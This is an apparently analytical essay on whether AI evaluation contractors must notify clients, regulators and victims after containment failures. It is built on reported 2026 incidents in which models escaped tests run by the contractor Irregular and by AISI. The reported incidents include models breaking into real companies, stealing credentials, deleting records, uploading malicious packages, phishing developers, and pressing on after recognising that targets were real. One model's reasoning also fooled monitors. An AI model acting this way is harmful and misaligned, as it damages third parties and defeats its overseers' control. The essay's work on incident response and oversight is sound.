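# Should AI evaluation contractors have to notify every affected client after a containment failure?

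## What evaluation contractors do, and the 2026 testing incidents

An evaluation contractor is an outside organisation that tests AI developers' models, usually for several developers at once. These clients want to learn before release what a new model could do if misused, such as help someone break into a company's network. A contractor tends to use the same test environment for all its clients, so a fault in that environment may affect several of them without their knowledge, and the contractor may be the only party able to see that they share the problem. Does the contractor then have to tell every affected client, and if so, how soon? What does it owe to regulators and to the people a model has harmed?

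Between 30 July and 18 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Irregular, a contractor of about 50 people, had run all of those tests.

A containment failure is a fault or escape that lets a model under test reach systems outside the test's intended boundary, even if it does no harm there. A client with a confirmed incident is a developer whose model is known to have acted on outside systems. An exposed client is one whose tests ran in the same faulty environment, but whose model is not yet known to have done so. A harmed third party is a person or organisation outside the test whose systems or data the model affected. The trigger is the event or knowledge that starts a legal or contractual duty to notify. Two older practices offer a comparison. Breach-notification statutes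 require an organisation to report a security breach to the people, customers or authorities concerned. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public, on an agreed timetable.

### Why developers use outside testers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives two reasons for working with outside partners. They offer a wider range of environments and scenarios than the company could build alone, and they assess its models independently. Irregular's test environment also spares the large AI companies from employing hundreds of security staff to do the testing by hand, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026).

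Most of the tests that matter here were capture-the-flag tests. An AI model is given a fictional scenario and told to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. The model has to choose its own method, because the test is meant to show what it comes up with. Anthropic has run such tests since February 2025, when it gave its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 40 challenges. Since the model is in effect ordered to attack, the test is harmless only as long as everything the model can reach was set up for the test.

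Developers also lower a model's safeguards for these tests. The versions of Claude that Anthropic sells run behind classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block requests for things like malware. Anthropic and OpenAI both switch classifiers off for some cyber evaluations because they want to know what the underlying model can do if someone gets round them. In the Irregular tests, Claude kept the safety training built into the model but ran without the classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic accepts that running models this way is safe only if the test is properly contained, and believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened.

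Containment can make a test less realistic, though. Real attackers use the internet, and a model cut off from it may look less capable than it is. Irregular's executives told the Israeli business daily Calcalist that a test does not represent reality if the model cannot use every available tool. Some of the firm's tests therefore deliberately include controlled internet access, which makes it harder to say what anyone expected the network settings to be.

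Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. By March 2025, Irregular had written that several leading AI developers used its evaluation platform. That September it raised $80 million at a $450 million valuation, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

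Several developers probably end up with the same firm because test scenarios are hard to build and easy to reuse. A convincing imitation of a company, with its machines, internal documents and a database worth stealing, takes skill and time to build, but it can then be used to test any developer's model. Time is also short. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a statement from August 2026, says that a pre-release evaluation usually involves thousands of simulated runs on at least two models, the one due for release and a baseline for comparison, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. A developer on that schedule has good reason to buy a scenario that already works, but any mistake in the scenario gets reused too.

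### The escape that started the search

The Irregular incidents came to light because of a separate incident at OpenAI that involved no contractor. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had broken out of an internal test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put the models in an isolated environment whose only opening was Artifactory, third-party software through which they could install packages. The models found a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) in Artifactory and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

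This was a containment failure in the strongest sense, because the models broke through restrictions that OpenAI had put in place. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and began to contain it before the two companies were in touch, and Hugging Face reported it publicly the week before OpenAI did. On 28 July OpenAI said that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it would continue to notify the owners of such services directly.

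OpenAI was testing its own models in its own environment, so there were no other clients to warn. But other organisations also run Artifactory, and OpenAI followed the established route for a software flaw by reporting it to the vendor so that the vendor could patch it.

In response, Anthropic began on 23 July to review the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found suspicious runs the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. All six runs had taken place in or around Irregular's test environment. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which fits Irregular's own estimate that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

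The problem was hard to detect because it was rare. Outside actions usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and looked much like what the model was supposed to be doing. Because the test consisted of attempted break-ins, a monitor that flagged them would have been of little use. Still, Anthropic conceded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

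### What the models did, and to whom

The most serious harm in Anthropic's July report came from Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a company for the model to attack, but the company's name matched a real website's domain. In four runs the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company on the internet and attacked it instead. The model took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning showed that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason.

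In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their tools. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's defences removed it. One system belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Mythos 5 had not targeted the company and had no prior information that it existed, but it obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Anthropic counts this company as the affected organisation and does not say who owned the other 14 systems, so the number of harmed third parties depends on whether those owners are included.

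The third incident involved an unreleased research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the system was real and stopped the attack.

In all three cases, Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The break-ins exploited weak passwords and similar basic lapses, and none took unusual skill. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

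The other three developers reported similar incidents in less detail. In a statement on outside tests of its models on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote that one model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's own data. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that a pre-release Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a vulnerability in early July, accessed information and altered a website's database. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May. Sabin (2026) reported for Axios, in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it guessed passwords in one case and used credentials left in a public repository in the other two. By her account, the model stopped once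 it determined that the companies were real.

Models from some of these developers probably targeted the same victim. Irregular wrote that different models had targeted the one real domain a limited number of times, and that the incident involved "a few" of its customers. If so, the site's owner was harmed several times. A notice from Anthropic alone would have covered only Claude's visits. Only Irregular, which had the logs of every client's runs, could have given the owner a full account.

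### One fault or several

Irregular has consistently described the incidents as one problem. A spokesperson told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, as ITPro reported, and the firm later described Google's in similar terms. In its August statement, Irregular traced the issue to a single scenario, in which the model plays a malicious employee trying to get sensitive data from a medium-sized company's database. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name does not belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The model's instructions contained the correct internal addresses for the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the models went there. In a handful, they went to the real domain, which they could reach because the environment was connected to the internet.

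This explains Opus 4.7's four runs and OpenAI's incident well, but it does not cover everything Anthropic found. Anthropic states that its three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios, and neither the PyPI upload nor the scan of 9,000 addresses had anything to do with a coincidence of names. All three involved an open internet connection. Irregular's statement is compatible with this, since the company wrote that it was concentrating on one incident and that most of the issues came down to internet access controls. The cause affects which clients count as exposed. An unlucky name would expose only the clients who ran that one scenario, while a faulty network setting would expose every client whose supposedly sealed tests ran with it, which could be a longer list.

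Accounts also differ on how the connection came to be open. Anthropic gave two slightly different descriptions, calling it a misconfiguration and "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not been fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that the tests typically had internet access. Lahav, the chief executive, said at a Bloomberg event in London on 3 November that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected the problem the same day. He also mentioned time pressure, according to EconoTimes.

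These versions can all be partly true. An engineer may leave a connection open because the scenario usually needs one, while the client writes a prompt assuming it is closed. But the versions have different implications for who should have noticed. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that keeping models off the internet during testing is a matter of "basic control measures". Semafor also reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had since cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

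### Who told whom

The table sets out the sequence as the companies and the press have reported it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's July report | Anthropic, by 24 July | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems | Google, by late July at the latest | Sabin |
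| Early July | Muse Spark 1.1 alters a real website's database | Meta, by early August at the latest | EconoTimes |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes the Hugging Face incident | The public | OpenAI |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its review, halts its cyber tests and identifies three incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic sends out notices | Irregular, and two of the three victims; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | Anthropic |
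| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| "Late July" | Irregular notifies the other "relevant labs" | Google, and presumably Meta; neither the firm nor the labs have given the days | Sabin |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings and names Irregular | The public | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account | The public | OpenAI |
| Early August | Meta confirms its incident | The public | EconoTimes |
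| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents | The public | Sabin |

Anthropic warned Irregular first, although a headline in The Next Web said Irregular had told four AI labs in late July that their models had breached systems. Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic's own review found it. By then, the January incident was about six months old. Irregular therefore learned of a fault in its own product from a customer, which had investigated only because a competitor had published an embarrassing report. Any rule that sets a notification deadline from the time a contractor discovers a failure must account for contractors that do not discover it.

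Once Irregular knew, it seems to have told the other developers quickly. It notified OpenAI two days after receiving Anthropic's notice and one day before Anthropic went public. OpenAI says Irregular also told it about related incidents at other labs, so OpenAI knew by 4 August at the latest that it was not the only lab affected. On this evidence, clients with confirmed incidents have little reason to complain about how quickly they were notified.

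On 7 August, after three affected developers had been named, a reporter asked Irregular whether there were any others. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that the company could not "go into further details", according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The spokesperson said that there were "no current open issues", but would not explain whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. Six weeks later, Irregular told Axios that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. If that is right, Irregular had already told at least one other client, Google, about a confirmed incident when it declined to answer the reporter.

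Irregular's August statement made things worse in one respect, because outsiders could not tell from it whether the list of affected clients was complete. The company wrote that it had timed publication to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their own processes. Google did not comment publicly until 18 September, so a reader in August would naturally have concluded that there were only three affected clients. Irregular may have meant "relevant" more narrowly, or it may have been protecting a client that had not yet decided to speak.

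Irregular has said that it notified the relevant labs, but it has not said publicly whether these included labs whose models had attacked nothing but whose tests had run over the same open connection. It has not published a list of its clients either. If any of those labs heard nothing from Irregular, they could have realized from the news on 30 July that they should check their own transcripts. Anthropic had come to check its own in much the same way a week earlier.

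Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the staggered announcements had distorted how people understood the events. She suggested that Irregular's customers made it look as if four companies had independently lost control of four models, which would be evidence about what AI can do, when the problem was substantially one badly configured test environment and so a matter of managing a supplier. I think she is right about the effect of the staggering, but her own description also seems too reassuring given what Anthropic found in September.

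### What came out later

In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside reviewer, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic reported this in September, and said that the same contractor had built the test and that a misconfiguration had again left the connection open. The total rose to seven runs. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, far beyond cyber evaluations. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

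The September account also described more serious harm. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. In September, it wrote that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. That difference matters considerably to the affected company, and it shows how much an early notice can leave out even when the sender is trying to be candid.

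Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. It had first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It said the models had believed, arguably with reason, that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had put too much trust in what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more ready to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

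In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the copy really was a simulation, but they count somewhat against Irregular's view that the name-clash incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. Irregular may well be right that most leading models could have broken into such a poorly defended site. But models seem to vary a good deal in whether they stop when they notice where they are. A client can learn how its own model behaved only from its own transcripts, so a notice saying that the environment was faulty and is now fixed would not be enough.

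Outside scrutiny has been slower. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. The initial eight-week term ran into November, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published findings on them by early December. Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI said it would take part. EconoTimes reported that the paper had no publication date as of 3 November.

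The clients were quicker to make practical changes. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, testers should run models in a sealed environment and verify that it is sealed before every evaluation, state in the prompt what is in and out of bounds, check that the challenge can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security drive had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The published conditions cover how to prevent and stop a containment failure, but not whom a tester must tell after one. Irregular does not seem to have suffered commercially. Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger.

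### A test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while Anthropic was reading its transcripts. AISI is a government body rather than a business, but it fits the definition of an evaluation contractor because it tests models from several developers. From 25 to 28 July, it ran a capture-the-flag exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. The internet access was intentional, not a misconfiguration, because AISI wanted the models to be able to fetch their own tools, as an attacker would.

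The prompt identified the networks that the models could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but it gave no rules for using the internet itself, OpenAI reported. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions, according to Cyber Daily. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the rest were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which posed online as fictitious people, slipped malware into a genuine software project and tried to phish real developers, as Martin recounts. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical report, as quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026).

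AISI detected the incident itself when its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. It stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, and published a report covering both developers' models on 4 August. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

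AISI took three times as long as Irregular to tell OpenAI, but it told the public almost immediately afterward. Irregular gave private notice quickly, but the public waited seven weeks for the fourth name. AISI had some advantages, as a public body with a single exercise to explain and models that had failed to break into anything. Irregular had customers whose models had damaged companies that might sue, and it left each customer to announce its own part.

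## When the duty begins and which clients count as affected

A contractor usually learns of a containment failure in stages. An engineer might first find that a supposedly sealed test environment has a working internet connection. The engineer might then search the logs and learn that a model used the connection to reach a real system, and, after a closer reading, that the model attacked that system. The contractor may not confirm until weeks later, if ever, that the attack did harm, such as stealing credentials or deleting records. A duty to notify could begin at any of these points, and the choice affects how many clients are told and how soon.

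### Fault, access, attack or harm

Waiting for confirmed harm would produce the fewest false alarms, but the owner of the damaged system is often best placed to confirm the harm and may not know about it until someone gets in touch. This happened with the victims Anthropic contacted in July. The rule would also have to specify whose harm counts. Irregular wrote in August that it had no evidence of anyone breaching a customer's systems or leaking a customer's data. If the duty had depended on harm to customers, Irregular would not have had to notify any of the four developers, because none of the victims had any part in the tests.

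An attack is easier to establish, but people could still disagree about whether two reported incidents count as attacks. Irregular reported that one model went to a second site with a name somewhat like the target's and collected credentials that someone had posted publicly. OpenAI reported that in AISI's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside service providers and put a server containing exploit code on the public internet, though there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

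OpenAI avoided that argument when it set a threshold for warning outside organisations about its own models' activity. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company started with cases where a model may have bypassed a security control, impaired a service or otherwise negatively affected a site. Because the threshold is "may have", OpenAI can send a notice before it has established exactly what the model did. By 30 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to McKay (2026) in *OpenAI Has Sent Notices of Sketchy AI Behavior to Over 100 Organizations*.

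Outside access is even easier to check when a test should be sealed, because any traffic to a public address is a failure, whatever the model was trying to do. But the contractor has to search each client's logs separately, which takes time. It can often confirm the fault itself quickly by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment, and the same fault was present for every client that used that environment. A duty that begins with the fault therefore gives clients the earliest warning, and it relies on information that the contractor has and they don't.

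Test environments are complicated, and engineers presumably find wrong settings in them all the time. If every one led to a notice, clients would soon stop reading the notices. The duty would therefore have to cover only faults that opened a way out of the test, and only if at least one client's model ran while it was open. An engineer who found an open connection before any test began would not have to notify anyone.

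A duty triggered only by faults would have missed the AISI case, because the institute had switched the internet on deliberately. The duty should also begin when a model acts on outside systems in ways the test did not allow. Both triggers depend on the contractor and client having agreed in writing where the boundary lies. Without that agreement, a contractor could sincerely believe that an open connection was not a fault. By Sabin's account, the developers and Irregular were not aligned on where the boundary lay.

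### Which clients should hear

The case for telling a client about a confirmed incident is very strong. The client may be about to release the model, and it needs the transcripts to work out whether the test or the model caused the behaviour. Anthropic took its own incidents more seriously after studying them for several weeks. The only good argument for delay is that the contractor may have misread a log, for instance by mistaking a simulated machine for a real one. That justifies a quick check, but not a full investigation.

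Fear of publicity is a weak reason to hold back notice, because a client told privately can still decide what to tell the public. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and judged that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

Exposed clients are the difficult group. The main reason to tell them is that they can do their own search and may find things the contractor missed. They know their own models and may hold records the contractor lacks, such as the model's written reasoning.

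They also have reason to care because an open connection can spoil the test. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, reported that models in CAISI's past tests had used the internet to find published answers to capture-the-flag challenges. This happened in at least 0.3% of the logs from one set of challenges. Irregular builds its own scenarios, so a model is less likely to find their answers online. But a model that attacks an unrelated website has stopped working on the test, and its score may then understate what it can do. Anthropic's affected runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A developer that relied on such results when deciding whether to release a model would want to know that the test conditions were wrong, even if the model had harmed nobody.

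But an early notice may be wrong. The contractor may have misidentified the fault, or warned a client whose tests never touched it. The client then pulls engineers off other work, perhaps delays a release, and finds nothing. More people also learn of an embarrassing problem, which makes a leak more likely. The search itself can be expensive. McKay reports that OpenAI's review of its models' past activity covers 50 petabytes of data, will take months and uses more than half a million dollars' worth of computing a day.

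These burdens look tolerable for most exposed clients. OpenAI was searching far more than one contractor's tests. Closer comparisons are Meta, whose security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic, which had identified its first three incidents by the day after it started looking. The early accounts published in 2026 mostly understated the problem rather than causing needless alarm. Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four, and its description of the damage got worse. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security matter and later attributed it to misaligned models. This pattern suggests that waiting is unlikely to produce a more reassuring picture. It may not carry over to contractors warning clients about possible failures, though, because companies describing their own failures have reasons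 to understate them.

Clients whose tests ran only in other environments have the weakest claim to notification. They have no runs to search, and a warning they cannot act on is mostly useless to them. The same engineers probably built their environments with the same habits, so a missed check in one environment suggests missed checks in others. That is an argument for notifying these clients, but it seems a better reason for the contractor to inspect their environments. If it finds the fault there too, those clients count as exposed, and it should notify them like the rest.

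But the contractor has to be honest about which clients shared an environment. It should count as affected every client whose tests relied on the faulty part, such as a network setting or a shared machine image, even if those clients ran different scenarios.

Once a failure becomes public, clients who don't count as affected will ask about it too. They should get a direct answer about whether the fault reached their tests and how the contractor checked. Irregular could decline to give Martin details, since a reporter has no contractual claim to an answer, but a contractor should not give a paying client the same reply.

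### How likely an exposed client is to have had an incident

A rough calculation helps show whether exposed clients face much risk. Let *p* be the chance that a single run leads to an incident, and *n* the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of no incidents is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Anthropic initially found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a client with 10,000 similar runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one incident, and the chance would pass 50% at around 32,600 runs. These run counts are realistic for a large developer, since Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before each release.

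The 19% figure is only an illustration, and there are several reasons not to lean on it:

- The runs are not independent. Four of Anthropic's six affected runs came from the same exercise and attacked the same company. A client that never used that exercise faced less risk than the formula suggests, and one that used it hundreds of times faced more.
- The 141,006 runs were not all Irregular's. They covered every cyber evaluation Anthropic reviewed in which Claude could have got online, while all the incidents occurred in or around Irregular's environment. If a third of the runs had been Irregular's (a made-up share, since Anthropic has not published the real one), the rate there would have been about one in 15,700 and the client's chance about 47%.
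- Three is a small number to estimate from. Even if the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval around a count of three would put the client's chance anywhere from about 4% to 46%.
- The count was too low, since Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

Irregular estimates that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs involve a containment failure. If the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, a client with 10,000 runs has up to a 63% chance of at least one failure.

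What happens in a run also depends on the model and on chance. When Anthropic re-ran its research model from earlier points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most cases, although it had stopped the first time. Two clients with the same number of runs in the same environment could easily have had different outcomes.

Uncertainty about whether an incident occurred is a reason to notify an exposed client, because the client has to investigate to find out. The contractor has no grounds for saying that an incident probably occurred, but it would be irresponsible to tell the client only that it is probably fine.

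### Days lost to notice, months lost to detection

A duty to notify clients as soon as the contractor knew of a fault would have changed surprisingly little if applied to the 2026 dates.

| Case | Time before anyone found it | Time from finding it to giving notice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, January | About seven months | Not published | Anthropic |
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's July report, April | About three months | Three days, Anthropic to Irregular | Anthropic |
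| Gemini, May | Two to three months | At most four days, Irregular to Google | Sabin |
| OpenAI's model in an Irregular test, date not published | Unknown | Two days after Irregular heard from Anthropic | OpenAI |
| AISI's exercise, 25–28 July | At most three days | Six days, AISI to OpenAI | OpenAI |

Under a duty to notify immediately, OpenAI would have heard two days sooner. Finding the fault earlier could have brought the notice forward by months and might have prevented some of the incidents, since Meta's model caused damage in early July, long after the failures of January, April and May. This assumes that the connection stayed open for the same reason throughout. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration in all four of its incidents but has not said whether it was the same one each time.

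Even a delay of a few days can matter. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on Thursday 23 July but did not notify Irregular until the following Monday. Irregular's evaluations usually take 48 to 72 hours, so another developer's could have started and finished in between, with the connection open. If Anthropic had warned Irregular on the Thursday, even just that a test machine seemed to be online, it might have protected everyone else. Clients should therefore also have a duty to report a suspected fault to the contractor as soon as they have reason to pause their own tests.

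In the AISI case, by contrast, most of the delay came after detection, so a notification deadline would do more good there than it would have done at Irregular. A deadline becomes more useful as contractors get better at detection.

### Duties to keep logs, search them and follow up suspicions

A duty that begins only with knowledge also lets a contractor avoid notifying clients by not looking for failures. Some statutes address this by treating an organisation as knowing what it should have known. For evaluation contractors, it would help to specify what they must do to detect failures.

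The client and the contractor both have to keep their records long enough to find incidents months later. Anthropic found the January incident in August. A company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days would have lost its record of that incident, and possibly of the April one too. Both need to keep records because they may hold different ones. For example, one may have the model's reasoning and the other the network traffic.

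Storing logs achieves little if no one reviews them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, commenting on the Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosures, noted that in both cases the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event. The firm recommends that organisations decide in advance who reviews the records, how often, and which findings they must escalate.

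CAISI's experience suggests that searching old tests is practical. It built an AI tool to search its past evaluation transcripts and found cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the method. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how staff started with deliberately "overzealous" AI reviewers, which flagged anything that might matter, such as any internet search, and then had people check the results and tighten the criteria. The reviewers produced many false positives on capture-the-flag tests, because test designers hide flags in so many ways, but improved considerably when given the intended solution for comparison. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several reviewers to reduce the effect of individual mistakes.

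CAISI also realised, from transcripts that other evaluators had published, that it had been running one coding benchmark with internet access while they ran it without. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular was similar but had far worse results.

This evidence is limited because CAISI was looking for cheating, which was many times more common in its logs than break-ins were in Anthropic's. A tool that reliably finds something that happens in one run out of a hundred may still miss something that happens in one out of 23,500. Anthropic used an AI-driven search in July and missed a whole set of transcripts. AI reviewers can also be fooled by what they read. When Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled them too.

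The simplest search is therefore the best place to start. Outside connections are much easier to search for than suspicious behaviour, because a sealed test should have no outside connections at all. Anthropic's wider search began with a scan for traces such as public internet addresses, which left only about 2% of the transcripts for Claude to read. A contractor could run an equivalent check on its network logs after every batch of tests, before anyone has reason to suspect a failure.

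A contractor should have to investigate when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a containment failure. Before the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is a stronger argument for the duty than anything in the Irregular case, where no published account says that the contractor ignored a warning. Reasonable grounds would include an unexplained outside connection, a complaint from a stranger, or a model's written remark that its target looks real. Another developer's public report of a similar failure should also count, since Anthropic had no other grounds to investigate.

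### What the first notice should contain

OpenAI's August account suggests that Irregular told it about the cause, the kind of site affected, the model's use of credentials found there, the steps taken since and related incidents at other labs. Irregular also said that its audit was still going on. For a client with a confirmed incident, this is a decent start, though OpenAI may have learned some of it in the days after the first notice.

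An exposed client needs something different, because it has to conduct a search. A letter to Meta from the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) is a useful guide to the questions that a client will soon face. She asked for a time-stamped account from the model's first unauthorised action through to the repair, for the full range of outside systems that the model could have reached, and for whether Meta was confident that it had found all the unauthorised access. Meta could hardly answer these without Irregular's help. Working back from them, a contractor's first notice to any affected client should include:

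- the client's own runs that took place in the faulty environment, with dates, models and run identifiers, and the period during which the connection was open, as far as the contractor knows it;
- what the fault was, whether the contractor has confirmed it or only suspects it, and whether it is now closed;
- whether the contractor has found outside activity in the client's runs, has searched and found none, or has not searched yet;
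- what the client should search for, such as the real domain that matched a fictional name, or the outside addresses that other runs contacted;
- a request to preserve all logs and to restrict who can read them, since they may contain a victim's stolen passwords;
- whether the fault affected other clients, without naming them;
- a person to contact and a date for the next update.

A contractor can truthfully write "We have no evidence that your model was involved" whether it has searched and found nothing or has not searched yet. This ambiguity is easy to introduce and especially harmful, because a client that reads the statement may decide not to investigate.

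None of this requires a finished investigation. The contractor could send most of the list within a day of confirming the fault and say what is missing. Transcripts can follow, especially where they contain other people's data. Irregular itself has suggested that companies agree beforehand on how to share such evidence, which would save them from negotiating it during an emergency.

A contractor that gives early notice also has a duty to correct it. OpenAI added a dated update to its first Hugging Face post eight days after publishing it, and a contractor can do the same privately for its clients. It should write again promptly if it finds another affected run, or learns that the damage was worse, the cause was different, or the fault was open for longer than it thought. It should tell a client just as promptly if the warning was mistaken, since the client may be holding back a model because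 of it. When the investigation ends, the contractor should send every client that received the first notice a final one explaining what it searched and what it could not check.

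## Laws that already make service providers notify their customers

Several laws already require a company to warn its customers when something goes wrong in its systems. Their wording could be reused for most parts of a similar duty on evaluation contractors. On the published facts, though, probably none of them obliged Irregular to notify its clients in July 2026. Most apply only when someone has obtained personal data or a service has stopped working, and neither had happened to the clients. Some of the companies that the models broke into, however, may have had to send notices of their own.

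### Why the data holder tells the owner first

Breach-notification statutes tend to have the company holding the data tell the organisation that owns it, and the owner then tells the individuals, because they are more likely to know and trust the owner. If someone steals patient records from a company that sends a hospital's bills, for example, the patients have probably never heard of that company and might take a letter from it for a scam. The hospital knows who they are and can judge what the theft means for them.

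California's version is section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, which CounselStack reproduces. A business that keeps computerised personal information it does not own must notify the owner "immediately following discovery" of a breach, if it knows or reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired the information. The owner then has 30 calendar days to tell the people concerned, under amendments that the law firm Mintz dates to 1 January 2026. The owner may take longer if it needs to establish the scope of the breach or restore its systems. The business holding the information may delay only if a law enforcement agency decides that notice would impede a criminal investigation.

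The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also starts with the service provider notifying its customer, but calls them the processor and the controller. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 33, a processor must notify the controller of a breach "without undue delay after becoming aware" of it. The controller then has 72 hours, where feasible, to tell the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them as well. The exception for low-risk breaches doesn't apply to processors, which must report every personal data breach and leave the judgement about risk to the controller.

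In US health care, a contractor that handles patient information for a hospital or insurer is called a business associate. *Notification by a business associate*, a federal HIPAA rule in the eCFR, requires the contractor to tell the hospital or insurer about a breach of unsecured patient information without unreasonable delay, and within 60 calendar days at most. The contractor must also, as far as possible, identify each patient affected, and pass on whatever else the hospital or insurer needs for its letters to patients, with the first notice or promptly as the information becomes available.

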